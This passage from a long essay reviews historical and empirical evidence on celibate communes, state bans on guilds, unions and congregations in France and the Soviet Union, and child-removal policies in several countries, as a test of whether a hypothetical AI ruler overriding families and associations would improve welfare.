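Celibacy might also have helped communes because it was hard to bear. In a commune that shares everything, a lazy member eats as well as a hard-working one, so it will attract people who want the food without the work. According to the costly signalling theory of religion, painful or inconvenient rules keep such people out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that life in a commune is worth 10 to a sincere believer and 4 to someone who only wants free meals. If the rules lower that value by 6 for both, the believer still gains 4 by joining, but the freeloader would lose 2 and so stays away.

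*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested the theory that communes last longer when they demand more of their members. It recorded the demands made by 83 nineteenth-century American communes, such as giving up alcohol, wearing plain or uniform clothes, handing over property or cutting contact with outsiders. Religious communes demanded more than twice as much as secular ones on average. The religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but demanding more made no clear difference among the secular ones. The results supported only some parts of the theory.

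This offers another explanation for Kanter's pattern. Celibacy asks a lot of members, and in the period she studied, the groups that required it were religious. Her celibate communes may have lasted because they were strict and religious. If so, a ban on meat or buttons might have helped them as much as a ban on marriage. The Hutterites support this reading, since they make heavy demands of their members but let them marry. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare equally strict religious communes that differed only in whether they allowed families. There may be too few of these for a convincing test.

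The Shakers also show a limit of the signalling theory. They rarely turned anyone away, and people who came only for the winter got food and shelter in return for a few months of celibacy. A rule like this deters people from staying for life but does little to deter someone who plans to leave in the spring.

Religion itself may matter less than these historical studies suggest. An analysis of 143 communes from 1776 to 1900 found that 63% of the religious ones survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. But Bader, Mencken and Parker, in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?* (2006), point out that most such studies compared the two groups without controlling for other differences. They tracked the survival of 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000. After they controlled for size, age, land ownership and several other factors, religion had no significant direct effect.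 Larger communes, older communes and those that owned their land were more likely to survive.

Those results don't overturn Sosis and Bressler's. Five years is a short time, and an old religious commune may have survived that long, and bought its land, because its members shared a faith. Bader and colleagues also worked from a voluntary directory that left out the Hutterites, and many of its communes asked far less of their members than the Shakers did. Few modern communes try to abolish the couple, so the evidence on that question comes mainly from a few dozen groups from more than a century ago.

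### Long life and good lives

Nobody in this dispute has shown that people were happier in the communes that lasted. Kanter chose 25 years because sociologists often treat it as one generation. A commune could last that long even if its members were miserable, provided they had nowhere else to go, while another might do its members a great deal of good for ten years and then close because they no longer needed it. The ruler in the earlier examples cares about well-being, so it should treat a commune's longevity only as a rough sign that members preferred to stay.

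Rubin and colleagues tried to measure a commune's success by its members' satisfaction instead of how long it lasted. They surveyed existing communes, used answers from 215, and concluded that the way a commune made decisions mattered more than anything else they measured. But they defined success by asking people whether their commune's decision-making was fair, functional and easy to understand, so this result is unsurprising. Usually one person answered for the whole commune, and that person may not have shared other members' complaints. They also cite research that ranks commune members among the happiest people anywhere. Some of this must come from selection, because the members had chosen communal life and most people who hated it had left before they could be surveyed.

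Selection also affects the historical comparisons, because the adults had volunteered. The children are closer to a random sample because they hadn't chosen to join, and they were more likely than the adults to leave the Shakers. At Oneida, the young people who had grown up with complex marriage were among those who most wanted to end it.

The surviving records probably make strict communes look more durable than they were. A commune that broke up after one winter rarely left a list of its rules, and the historian Yaacov Oved's catalogue of 277 American communes includes many about which little is known. If strict groups often failed within months and left no records, researchers would know mainly about the strict groups that lasted.

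### An Austrian commune without couples

In the early 1970s the Austrian artist Otto Muehl founded the AAO, a commune based mainly at Friedrichshof, a farm estate near Vienna. According to SNAC's *Muehl, Otto, 1925-2013*, an archive record, it aimed at free sexuality, common property and the collective education of children, and wanted to destroy middle-class marriage. It forbade members to form couples. According to German Documentaries' description of a film made with people who grew up there, the commune also meant to abolish the relationship between parents and children, so that the children would grow up "unspoilt" by the nuclear family. At its peak in 1983 it had 600 members.

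Muehl's commune lasted less than 20 years, which Kanter would have counted as a failure. In 1991, some months after the commune broke up, an Austrian court convicted Muehl of sex with minors, rape and drug offences, and sentenced him to seven years in prison. He apologised to his young victims in 2010 (Washington Examiner, *Controversial Austrian artist Otto Muehl dies*, 2013). Even w-k.art, an art website that attributes the conviction to "different moral codes", blames authoritarian leadership for the commune's failure.

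Oneida and the AAO, which had different beliefs and were a century apart, both banned exclusive couples. In both, a male leader had great influence over who slept with whom and used that influence to get access to girls. Whoever enforces a ban on couples needs to know about people's private lives and have power over them. Both communes had also weakened the claims of parents, the people best placed to object on a child's behalf. The Shakers' leaders had no comparable scandal, perhaps because they had to obey the same celibacy rule as everyone else. Three communes are too few to establish a general law, and children suffer sexual abuse in ordinary families as well. But an AI ruler that banned couples would need a good deal of surveillance to enforce the ban, even if it had no interest in exploiting anybody.

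Most of what outsiders know about the children of Friedrichshof comes from the trial and from the accounts they gave as adults. Paul-Julien Robert, who was born there, made the film *My Fathers, My Mother and Me* (2012) about growing up without knowing which of the men was his father. *Das Werk des Täters* (Pausackl, 2025) reports that four women have reopened the case, and asks what part politicians played and whether Muehl was able to go on abusing people after he left prison. *Otto Mühl, nicht Künstler, sondern Täter* (Mattheiß, November 2026) reports that a new museum in Vienna had hoped to restore Muehl's reputation as an artist but failed because of his crimes.

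## What happened where states dissolved associations?

The communes banned couples only among people who had joined them. France in 1791 and the Soviet Union after 1917 closed associations across the whole country that other people had built and wanted to keep. Both governments began by removing privileges that harmed outsiders and then went much further.

### The case against guilds

A guild was an association of people in one trade, such as weavers or tailors. In most European towns, nobody could practise the trade without the guild's licence. In *The Economics of Guilds*, Ogilvie (2014) argues that guilds lasted because they suited both their members and rulers. The ruler gave the guild a legal monopoly, the guild raised prices, and the ruler took a share of the profit.

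Few people could join guilds. Guilds rarely admitted women, though they gave masters' widows limited rights, and most shut out Jews, migrants and anyone who couldn't pay the entry fee. Guild masters made up at most 5% of the inhabitants of Paris, a city of half a million where the metal-engravers' guild allowed only 20 masters. The University of Cambridge's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guilds* points out that guilds needed rules to exclude women and Jews because masters often wanted to employ them and customers wanted to buy from them. This counts against the view of some historians that guilds merely shared the prejudices of their time.

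Courts and guilds enforced those rules. In 1662 a court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. In 1669 a town court fined a weaver the average yearly wage of a maidservant for letting a female servant weave. A pinmakers' guild in Normandy fined a worker five years' wages in 1781 for leaving his master.

Guilds also trained apprentices and checked the quality of goods, and some historians think these services outweighed the harm. Eric Wilhelm found that cities with craft guilds grew 7% to 9% faster per century than cities without them (reported in Wabash College, 2025). However, growing cities had more craftsmen to form guilds, so the growth may have caused the guilds. A guild that stopped villagers from weaving might also have driven some of them into town, which would enlarge the city without making the country richer.

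### France bans the trade association

Turgot, a reforming minister of Louis XVI, abolished most French guilds in early 1776. According to Macmillan's *A History of Western Society*, popular protest led to his fall, and by August the king had begun to restore the guilds. The revolutionary National Assembly tried again in March 1791. It ended the guilds' privileges and let anyone who bought a state licence practise a trade.

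Some workers thought the new freedom included the freedom to bargain together. Wahnich's *Isolating citizens* describes how the carpenters of Paris went on strike that April, formed a Fraternal Union and set a minimum wage of 50 sous a day. They asked the city to arbitrate between them and their employers. The city refused, on the grounds that each worker and employer should agree on a wage between themselves.

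The deputy Isaac-René-Guy Le Chapelier saw the union as a guild under a new name. On 14 June he told the Assembly that "there is now only the particular interest of each individual and the general interest", and that nobody should be allowed to come between citizens and the nation by offering them an intermediate interest. His view was close to Rousseau's suspicion of factions. The workers said they also met to help members who were sick or out of work. Le Chapelier answered that the nation should provide work and relief, though it had no system ready to provide either.

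The Assembly passed his law the same day. *Le Chapelier Law*, from the Center for History and New Media, gives the full text. When people of the same trade met, they could not elect a president, keep accounts or draft rules about "their alleged common interests". Officials could not accept a petition in the name of a trade. Anyone who led an agreement on wages or prices was fined 500 livres and lost the rights of an active citizen for a year. At 20 sous to the livre, the fine equaled 200 days' pay at the carpenters' own rate. If the agreement or its posters threatened employers or people who worked for less, the penalty was 1,000 livres and three months in prison.

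In September, according to the Archives parlementaires, Le Chapelier told the Assembly that political clubs could become as dangerous as they had been useful. The Assembly restricted their activities, but the Jacobin clubs kept spreading and soon dominated the revolution.

On paper the June law applied equally to employers and workers, but a few employers could agree on wages in private, while hundreds of workers could hardly do so without a meeting. Napoleon's penal code of 1810 made the inequality explicit. Employers who combined to unfairly lower wages risked up to a month in prison, while workers who combined to raise them risked up to three months, and their leaders up to five years. The code also required the government's permission for any association of more than 20 people. Alexis de Tocqueville was writing under these rules when he warned of a mild despotism over isolated citizens.

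The bans didn't stop workers from organising. Journeymen kept up their old brotherhoods, and others formed mutual-aid societies that insured members against illness and sometimes paid strikers. Silk weavers in Lyon divided their society into groups of fewer than 20 to stay within the penal code's limit. When the government closed this loophole in 1834, the weavers joined an uprising, and hundreds of people died before the army put it down.

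France was slow to restore the right to associate. It legalised strikes in 1864 and unions in 1884, 93 years after Le Chapelier's law. From 1901, people could form almost any kind of association without permission, but religious orders still needed the state's authorisation.

### Did abolishing guilds make people richer?

French armies abolished guilds in many of the places they occupied. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), found that the parts of Germany the French had occupied went on to urbanise faster than other parts, especially after 1850. They treat urban growth as a sign of economic growth. But the French also brought a new civil code, equality before the law and an end to many feudal dues, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of abolishing guilds.

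Ogilvie notes that guilds had little or no power in the English cities of Manchester, Leeds and Birmingham, which overtook the old guild towns. These cities had other advantages, such as nearby coal, but opening trades to outsiders probably helped.

Neither comparison supports Le Chapelier's law. Any gain came from letting outsiders weave cloth or make pins, which the March decree had already allowed. The June law's ban on unions may have kept wages lower, which would have helped employers, but a welfare maximiser would also have to count what the workers lost.

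### Soviet societies and unions

The Bolsheviks distrusted any organisation they did not control, even one that was useful to them. In July 1921, during a famine, they allowed prominent non-communists to form a public relief committee. Within weeks, after American aid had been secured, they closed it and arrested most of its members. They also suppressed the Scouts, and in 1922 they founded their own children's organisation, the Pioneers.

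The Soviet government kept the trade unions under Party control because it found this more useful than closing them. During the 1920s the unions could still complain about working conditions. In 1929 Stalin removed their leader, Mikhail Tomsky, who wanted them to keep defending workers. In 1933 the state gave them the labour ministry's duties, including sickness pay. Most workers belonged to a union, but it could no longer oppose their employer, which was usually the state.

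By the mid-1930s even loyal societies risked being closed. In 1935 the Party closed the Society of Old Bolsheviks, whose members had joined before the revolution, and a society of people whom the tsars had imprisoned or exiled. Both gave their members a reason to meet and a history that Stalin did not control, although neither was likely to restore capitalism.

### What the 1929 law left of a church

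Before the revolution the Orthodox Church was part of the state, which paid some of its costs and had it teach religion in schools. In January 1918 the Bolsheviks separated the church from the state and from schools. They also nationalised church property and took away the legal status that a church needed to own anything.

The Soviet law of 8 April 1929 banned many of a congregation's remaining activities. The text, reproduced in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Law on Religious Organizations*, allowed 20 adults to register a religious society and use a building for worship free of charge. The society could not help members with money, run a cooperative, offer medical care or open a library. It could not hold special meetings for children, young people or women, or organise Bible study, handicraft groups or excursions. Its building could hold only the books needed for services.

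Officials received a list of the members and could remove people from the society's executive. They could take the building if they decided it was needed for state or public use, though believers had two weeks to appeal. A congregation that did not register within a year counted as closed.

The law allowed people to pray together but banned almost everything else that made a congregation an intermediate institution. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Law on Religious Organizations* says the law was little stricter than rules already in force in 1923. The larger change was in how officials used the rules. By 1939 only a few hundred Orthodox churches were still open, out of about 50,000 before the revolution, and the police had shot tens of thousands of clergy and active believers.

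### How many people still believed?

In its census of 6 January 1937, Orthodox Christmas Eve, the Soviet government asked everyone aged 16 or over whether they were religious. Stalin had edited the form himself and seems to have added the question. *Pravda*, the Party's newspaper, announced that day that there would be very few believers.

*Believers' Responses to the 1937 and 1939 Soviet Censuses* (Corley, 1994) gives the results that the government suppressed. About 55.3 million people, or 56% of adults, called themselves believers, and 42.2 million said they did not believe. Fewer than a million gave no answer.

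People had good reasons to lie about their beliefs. Rumours spread that the state would tax believers, deport them or expel them from collective farms, and some people hid from the census-takers. Other rumours gave people a reason to claim belief, such as one that churches would reopen if enough believers registered. Corley still thinks the figures are broadly right. Since admitting to belief was dangerous, they are more likely to be too low than too high.

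The census also recorded a population several million smaller than Stalin had claimed, partly because of the famine. The police arrested the census's director and later shot him. In September *Pravda* printed a statement that the count had involved "crude violations of the principles of statistical science", according to *The Lost Census* from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History. The government held a new census in 1939 and left out the question on religion.

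Among people aged 70 or over, 93% said they believed, compared with 35% of those aged 16 to 19, who had grown up almost entirely under Soviet rule. Some of the young may have become religious later, and they had more to lose by admitting belief, since they could be denied a university place for it. But the gap is so wide that Soviet schools, youth groups and church closures had probably changed what many young people believed.

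In October 1990 the Soviet Union passed a law guaranteeing freedom of religion. Codevilla's *Commentary on the New Soviet Law on Freedom of Conscience* reproduces the law. The Pew Research Center reported in 2014 that the share of Russian adults who called themselves Orthodox rose from 31% in 1991 to 72% in 2008, but the share who went to services at least once a month rose only from 2% to 7%.

Religious identity thus returned much more strongly than congregations did. Families could baptise a child in secret or keep an icon at home, but a parish youth group needs people who know how to run one, and the state had forbidden such groups for 61 years. This can't fully explain the difference, because many Swedes also belong to a church they seldom visit, and for some Russians "Orthodox" mostly means Russian. In the former East Germany, most people still belong to no church.

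### Joining less

In the mid-1990s, people in formerly communist countries belonged to fewer organisations than people in the other countries surveyed, although many had expected clubs and charities to flourish once communism ended. In *The Weakness of Postcommunist Civil Society*, Howard (2002) used surveys from 1995 to 1997 that asked people in 31 countries whether they belonged to any of nine kinds of organisation, including churches, sports clubs, unions and charities. People averaged 0.91 memberships in formerly communist countries, 1.82 in countries that had been under other kinds of authoritarian rule, and 2.39 in older democracies. Russians averaged 0.65.

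Howard also interviewed people in Russia and eastern Germany. Many distrusted organisations because the communist state had made them join its own. An East German secretary recalled telling herself after reunification, "I'm not joining anything ever again." Others relied on close friends, whom they had needed under communism to get scarce goods and speak freely. Some were disappointed by what followed communism.

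Low membership does not prove past repression, since Japan averaged only 0.92. Formerly communist countries also differed from the others in wealth and religion, and most went through a deep economic crisis in the 1990s. In *Associated with the Past*, Pop-Eleches and Tucker (2013) tried to separate these causes. Their main analysis covered about 124,000 people. They left out unions because many people still belonged to the old compulsory ones.

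Their model estimates a number, *b*, for the effect of living in a formerly communist country. If people elsewhere have *M* memberships on average, similar people in formerly communist countries are expected to have

*M* × e^*b*

With no adjustments *b* is −0.896, and e^−0.896 is about 0.41, so people in formerly communist countries had 59% fewer memberships.

| Comparison | *b* | Fewer memberships |
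|---|---|---|
| Formerly communist countries with all others, no adjustments | −0.896 | 59% |
| Adjusted for education, age, income and similar differences | −0.693 | 50% |
| Also adjusted for how often people attend religious services | −0.514 | 40% |
| Also adjusted for recent economic performance | −0.435 | 35% |
| East Germans with West Germans | −0.313 | 27% |

The adjustments may remove part of communism's effect. Communist governments deliberately reduced churchgoing, so holding churchgoing constant hides part of what they did. East and West Germans shared a language and most of their history, so comparing them is fairer, but West Germans had also lived under the Nazis, who closed independent associations too. The German gap may therefore understate the effect of communism.

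People who had spent more years under communism joined fewer organisations, and years spent under it between ages 6 and 17 mattered most. This suggests the gap will shrink as younger people replace older ones. In *The weakness of postcommunist civil society reassessed*, Foa and Ekiert (2016) also question whether civil society is weak throughout the region, and argue that Central European countries have diverged from most of the former Soviet Union.

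These comparisons measure the effect of communist rule as a whole, so they can't show how much of it came from closing associations. Howard's interviews suggest that the compulsory replacements caused much of the harm. Even without arresting anyone, an AI ruler that replaced every club with a better one and required people to attend might have the same effect.

### Informers, camps and trust

Two studies examine the surveillance and terror that communist governments used to stop people from organising independently. In the 1980s about 1% of East Germans secretly informed on colleagues, friends and neighbours for the Stasi, the state security ministry. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch asked whether people in places with more informers trusted each other less after reunification.

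The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people were already suspicious of each other, so simply comparing counties could mislead. Each Stasi district office decided how heavily to spy on its own area, while the central government in Berlin made almost all other policy. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on either side of a district border, and used only the differences in spying that came from the district offices' general practices.

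They found that raising the density of informers by one standard deviation, which is more than a third of the average density, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation. That is enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile of trust to about the 46th. The same increase reduced monthly income by 84 euros. The main threat to these results is that districts may have differed in more than spying, for instance if a harsh local Party leader also treated people worse in other ways.

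*Stalin and the origins of mistrust* (Nikolova, Popova and Otrachshenko, 2022) used a 2016 survey of about 16,400 people in ten former Soviet countries and Mongolia. People who lived within 10 km of a former gulag (forced labour camp) scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of trust than people who lived further away. They were also less likely to vote (73% compared with 77%), according to Brookings' *Past political repression creates long-lasting mistrust*.

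The Soviet government did not place camps at random, and nobody surveyed trust before it built them. Nikolova and colleagues argue that the areas around the camps had been unusually literate, and so were probably more trusting to begin with. If so, the true effect is larger than they estimate. But their simplest estimate is only weakly significant, and it loses significance once they account for personal differences such as education and wealth. Released criminals who settled near the camps may also have made local people wary for reasons unrelated to political terror.

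People near the camps were no less likely to belong to a civic group, so lower trust can't easily explain the gap Howard found, at least in these countries. The habit of not joining may depend more on people's experience of organisations than on whether they trust strangers.

### Ending a privilege or forbidding people to meet

Both revolutions had a strong case for their first step, which was to end powers that members of associations had been using against other people. Under the guilds' monopoly, a widow could lose her shop and a villager could be punished for buying a cheap coat. A state church taught its doctrine to children whose parents did not believe it. But the later bans, such as forbidding carpenters to elect a president or a congregation to open a library, protected hardly anyone.

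London's guilds show that an association can outlive its privileges. By 1600 they were losing their power to decide who could work in the city, and Ogilvie describes how they turned to dinners and business contacts instead. Some of them still exist. England did suppress other associations. The Crown dissolved the religious guilds in the 1500s, and Parliament banned workers' combinations in 1799. But Londoners who liked their guild could keep it once it posed little threat to anyone else.

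The distinction is harder to apply when an association can do harm without any legal privilege. If every tailor in a town agrees to double prices, customers suffer even though anyone may open a shop. Le Chapelier treated a wage agreement among carpenters as the same offence. Many countries now forbid competing firms to fix prices but let workers bargain together, mainly because a single worker has little power against an employer. An AI ruler might draw that line elsewhere, but it could still ban a harmful agreement while letting the tailors meet, keep accounts and petition it to change the rule.

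## When has overriding families or groups done good?

Some interventions in families and groups have helped, although many attempts to abolish them failed. A government that never interfered would leave children with parents who beat or starve them, and would have let guilds keep fining people for weaving. Researchers have tested a few of the helpful interventions more rigorously than anyone tested the kibbutz or the Soviet canteens.

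### The Church and the clan

One of the largest benefits claimed for interfering with families was unplanned and took about a thousand years to appear. In the early Middle Ages, many Europeans belonged to clans that owned property together. Cousins married to keep alliances strong, and some men had several wives. The Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, gradually forbade much of this. It banned marriage between cousins, and early in the second millennium it extended the ban as far as sixth cousins. It also opposed arranged marriages, ended legal adoption and often required newly married couples to set up their own households. By 1500, much of Europe lived in small, fairly independent families.

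In *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (2019), Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues argue that this changed how people think. A clan rewards loyalty to relatives and obedience to elders, whereas people without one have to get on with strangers. The researchers compared the number of centuries each country had spent under the Western Church with measures of individualism, conformity and trust, including blood donations and diplomats' unpaid parking tickets in New York. The correlation with a combined scale was 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect match.

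Countries differ in too many ways for this to settle the matter. A better comparison used about 14,600 people born in Europe to immigrant mothers, and compared only those living in the same country. For each additional thousand years the mother's home country had spent under the Western Church, trust in other people was 0.2 standard deviations higher. Because people in the same country share laws and a government, the difference probably came through their families and communities.

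The link to the marriage bans is the weak point. The Eastern Church, which became the Orthodox Church, had milder rules and enforced them less enthusiastically, so it should have had less effect. Schulz and colleagues found this pattern when they compared countries. But among the children of immigrants, a century under the Eastern Church was associated with larger differences in individualism and conformity than a century under the Western Church. Strong kinship also predicted lower trust among families from places that neither Church had much influenced. The evidence that clans and trust are connected is therefore better than the evidence that the Western Church's bans caused the change, and Schulz and colleagues accept that there is no decisive historical experiment.

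It is also unclear whether weaker clans made people better off. Jonathan Beauchamp, one of the researchers, said in Harvard's *Mapping the end of incest and dawn of individualism* (2019) that the team was not calling weaker kinship better, since close families provide a financial safety net. The Church was not necessarily benevolent either. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued in 1983 that it gained land when people died without heirs.

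Even if the bans did good, they are a poor model for a central planner. Joseph Henrich, another of the researchers, argues in *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020) that guilds, monasteries, universities and self-governing towns took over much of what clans had done. Europeans lost one kind of intermediate institution but were free to build others. The Soviet government and the Le Chapelier law did not let people build such replacements.

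### When investigators disagree

Taking a child from its parents is the most drastic way most governments override families. It is hard to tell whether this helps, because children in foster care usually come from worse homes than other children and would probably do worse even if they had not been removed.

Doyle (2007) avoided this problem in *Child Protection and Child Outcomes*. Child-protection offices in Illinois generally gave each new case to the next investigator on a list. Some investigators recommended removal more often than others, so a child's chance of going into foster care depended partly on luck.

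Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict investigators remove 30 of every 100 children and lenient ones remove 20. Later, 20 of the strict investigators' 100 children appear before a juvenile court, compared with 17 of the lenient investigators' 100. The choice of investigator changed what happened to only ten children in each hundred, so those ten must account for the three extra court cases:

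(20 − 17) ÷ (30 − 20) = 0.3

Removal therefore raised a borderline child's chance of going to court by 30 percentage points. This calculation assumes that strict investigators affect children only by removing them. It also does not measure the effect of removal on the 20 children whom every investigator would remove, some of whom might otherwise have died.

Doyle studied children who were between 5 and 15 when someone first reported their parents. Among 15,039 children in the Chicago area, he estimated that removal raised a borderline child's chance of appearing in juvenile court by 35 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 62). He also estimated that removal cut earnings in early adulthood by $1,296 a quarter. That is more than the whole group's average earnings of $1,044, which is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure. Doyle concluded only that removal was unlikely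 to bring large benefits for borderline children. In a follow-up, he found that borderline children also had fewer arrests as adults if they stayed at home.

*Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains* (Gross and Baron, 2021) applied the same method to 242,233 investigations in Michigan from 2008 to 2016 and found the opposite result. Of the borderline children who stayed at home, 25.5% were the alleged victims in a later investigation, and removal lowered this by 13.2 percentage points. Removal also added about ten days of school attendance a year and raised maths scores by about a third of a standard deviation, though the maths estimate is imprecise. Baron and Gross report in *Summary of "Is There a Foster Care-To-Prison Pipeline?"* that, by age 19, police had arrested 37% of the borderline children left at home but only 12% of those who went into foster care.

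In Sweden, taking children from their parents seems to have killed some of the children it was meant to protect. *Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025) studied cases that went to court because the parents or the child refused consent. Courts assigned these cases to judges more or less at random. For a borderline child, removal raised the risk of dying by the year they turned 19 from 1.8% to 8.6%. Most of the extra deaths were suicides by children who were still in care.

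### Why the results differ

Foster care was much shorter and more stable in Michigan than it had been in Illinois. The Illinois children Doyle studied typically spent four years in care, or five in the Chicago area, while the borderline children in Michigan spent 19 months. In 1998, 45% of foster children in Illinois had lived in at least three homes, compared with 31% in Michigan during the later study.

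Michigan's removals also seem to have improved the parents. In the first year, children in foster care did no better than those who stayed at home. Their gains appeared several years after removal, when about 85% were back with their parents. While the children were away, the state offered the parents drug treatment, counselling and parenting classes, and a judge had to agree that the home was safe before a child could return. Parents whose children had been removed were less likely to abuse or neglect a child later. Offering similar services without removing the child had little measurable effect, so the prospect of getting the child back may have given parents a reason to change.

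The Swedish children were a different group. About half were in court because of their own behaviour, such as drug use or crime, and the authorities could put them in secure institutions with other troubled teenagers. In Michigan, nearly all the borderline children went first to relatives or another family. Helénsdotter read the official Swedish files on deaths from unnatural causes. Poor care, including long breaks in psychiatric treatment, had contributed to more than half of these deaths, and violence or bad influence from other young people had contributed to a fifth.

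Age seems to matter too. Doyle found clear harm only among children aged ten or over, while Gross and Baron found clear gains only among those aged ten or under. In *The Causal Impact of Removing Children from Abusive and Neglectful Homes*, Bald, Chyn and colleagues found that removing children investigated before the age of six raised girls' test scores but had no detectable effect on boys. Gross and Baron object that these results could be biased because the study left out cases where investigators had found too little evidence of abuse, so the investigators' own decisions determined which cases were studied.

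The length and quality of care are better explanations for the different results than greater danger in Michigan's borderline cases, although nobody has randomly varied either to check. Michigan removed children after only 2% of the investigations in the study, while about a quarter of Doyle's children went into care at some point, which could suggest that Michigan removed children only in more dangerous cases. But those figures count different things, and Gross and Baron looked for evidence that their borderline children faced greater risks at home and found little.

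The best recent evidence on the average child in care, rather than the borderline case, is from Denmark. Cavalca, Ejrnæs and Gørtz (2026), in *Before and after out-of-home placement*, followed about 20,000 children for two years before and after they first went into care, and compared them with children who went into care three years later. School absence fell by about 15 percentage points and criminal charges by about 6. But charges had risen shortly before removal and probably prompted some of the removals, so part of the fall might have happened anyway.

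Researchers could learn this about borderline cases only because investigators and judges disagreed. An AI ruler that applied one standard to every family would treat them more consistently, but it would lose the accidental comparisons that can show whether its standard is wrong. To get such comparisons, it would have to vary the standard on purpose, which would mean removing some children from their families as part of an experiment.

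### From institutions to families in Bucharest

Romania's communist government banned most abortions in 1966 to increase births, as Stalin's government had done 30 years earlier. Many parents could not afford the children they had and left them with the state. By the time the government fell in 1989, more than 100,000 children lived in institutions, where staff worked in shifts and one person might look after a dozen or more infants.

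In 2001 the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah began a trial called the Bucharest Early Intervention Project. They chose 136 children aged 6 to 31 months from six institutions and randomly assigned half to foster families that the project recruited, paid and supported. The other half stayed in institutional care. A third group of 72 children had always lived with their own parents.

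| Result | Institutional care | Foster families | Always with parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ at four and a half | 73 | 81 | 109 |
| Securely attached at three and a half | 18% | 49% | 65% |

Foster care also halved the share of children with anxiety or depression at age four and a half, from 44% to 22%. It did not reduce behavioural disorders such as ADHD. Children who moved to a family earlier tended to do better, but this evidence is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign the age at which children moved.

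The trial probably understates how much the foster families helped. The researchers let children in the institutional group leave whenever a family could take them, and many did, but the analysis still counted them in that group. The gap between the foster children and those who had always lived with their parents is harder to interpret because the researchers could not randomly assign children to those two groups. Differences in the parents' health or poverty may explain some of it.

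In the trial, the state replaced an institution with a family. Parents had already given up most of the children, so the trial did not test removing children from bad homes, though it is sometimes cited as evidence for that. It is evidence against the AI ruler's public homes if they resemble the Romanian institutions. It can't show that good public homes would fail, since kibbutz infants who spent long days in group care but slept at home did well.

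The foster parents were not related to the children but still gave them much of what they had lacked. Young children seem to need a few adults who stay with them, and these don't have to be their biological parents. This gives some support to a ruler that wants to replace dangerous parents with other devoted adults, but very little to one that wants to replace families in general.

### Removing Indigenous children in Australia

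From about 1910 to 1970, Australian governments took many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children from their families, and the officials often believed they were being kind. A. O. Neville, who had run Aboriginal affairs in Western Australia for 25 years, wrote in 1947 that "the native must be helped in spite of himself". Officials especially wanted to take children with some white ancestry, whom they hoped to absorb into white society.

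Officials often didn't need to show that a child was in danger before removing them. In New South Wales, a 1915 law let the Aborigines Protection Board take Aboriginal children without proving neglect in court. The historian Peter Read found that some officials wrote only "for being Aboriginal" on the form where they had to give the Board's reason for taking a child.

*Bringing Them Home*, the 1997 report on these removals by Australia's Human Rights and Equal Opportunity Commission, estimated that governments had removed between one in ten and one in three Indigenous children during those decades. The commission received evidence from 535 Indigenous people. Many had grown up believing that their parents were dead or had rejected them, because staff had told them so. Almost a fifth of the witnesses who had lived in institutions reported physical assaults there.

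Critics replied that the witnesses had volunteered, that nobody had cross-examined them, and that some of the children had been in real danger at home. These are fair objections to using the testimony to estimate how common abuse was. But they don't justify the policy, because the laws themselves let officials act on little evidence.

The policy also failed to deliver the schooling and jobs that officials had promised. The inquiry cited a 1994 national survey in which people who had been removed were no better educated than other Indigenous people and no more likely to have a job. They were about twice as likely to describe their health as fair or poor (29% compared with 15%) and to report more than one arrest in the previous five years (22% compared with 11%). In 2018 the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare found that survivors of these removals were about three times as likely as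 other Indigenous people of similar age to have been in prison in the previous five years.

These are simple comparisons, without the random assignment that Doyle used. Children taken from violent or neglectful homes might have had worse lives than others even if removal helped them. But officials chose many of these children by ancestry, so bad homes explain less of the difference than they would in ordinary child protection.

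### What the better cases had in common

| Case | Evidence about the particular child | Where the children went | Outside check | Could they go back? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Investigation of abuse or neglect | Mostly relatives or foster families | Court | Most did, usually within two years | Better for borderline children |
| Illinois | Investigation of abuse or neglect | Relatives or foster families, often several in turn | Court | Yes, but often after years | Worse for borderline children |
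| Sweden | Danger at home or the child's own behaviour | Foster homes, group homes and secure institutions | Court | Yes | Worse for borderline children |
| Bucharest | Already in an institution | Foster families | Child-protection authorities | Some did | Better |
| Australia, about 1910 to 1970 | Often only ancestry | Institutions, missions and white families | Often none beforehand | Officials often prevented it | Worse, on weaker evidence |

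No single safeguard was enough. In Sweden, a court considered evidence about a suicidal teenager's own case, but this could not protect him after the judge had sent him to a home that neglected his treatment. Courts usually examine the family closely before a removal and know much less about the place where the child will live. A ruler could correct this by requiring evidence that the new home would be better, as well as evidence that the old one was bad.

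When children can return home, the authority's mistakes do less damage and parents have something to work for, which may explain much of Michigan's success. But some children should not go home, and a rule that pushed every family towards reunion would put those children back in danger.

Evidence about each family matters because most investigated families are not dangerous enough to justify removal, as even strict investigators in Michigan agreed. But such evidence doesn't guarantee fair treatment. Australian authorities must now assess each child's case, yet Indigenous children are still more than ten times as likely as other children to be in care. Poverty and the lasting effects of earlier removals probably explain part of this, and biased judgments may explain some of the rest.

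Outside review is most valuable when officials feel sure they are helping. On Christmas Day 1957, an Aboriginal family in South Australia sent their 13-month-old son, Bruce Trevorrow, to hospital with a stomach illness. He recovered, and officials gave him to a white foster family without telling his parents. When his mother wrote to ask when he could come home, the Aborigines department replied that the doctors still needed to treat him. He did not live with her again until he was ten. In 2007 a court ruled that the department had acted unlawfully and had known at the time that it lacked the power to take him. The judge awarded him 525,000 Australian dollars, and he died the following year.

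## Would a far more capable ruler avoid these failures?

The officials who took Bruce Trevorrow from his parents broke the law, and for years nobody stopped them. Most of the other planners in this history were poor, self-interested, or ignorant of what children need. A defender of AI rule can reply that their failures are weak evidence about a ruler with none of these faults.

### The case for handing over power

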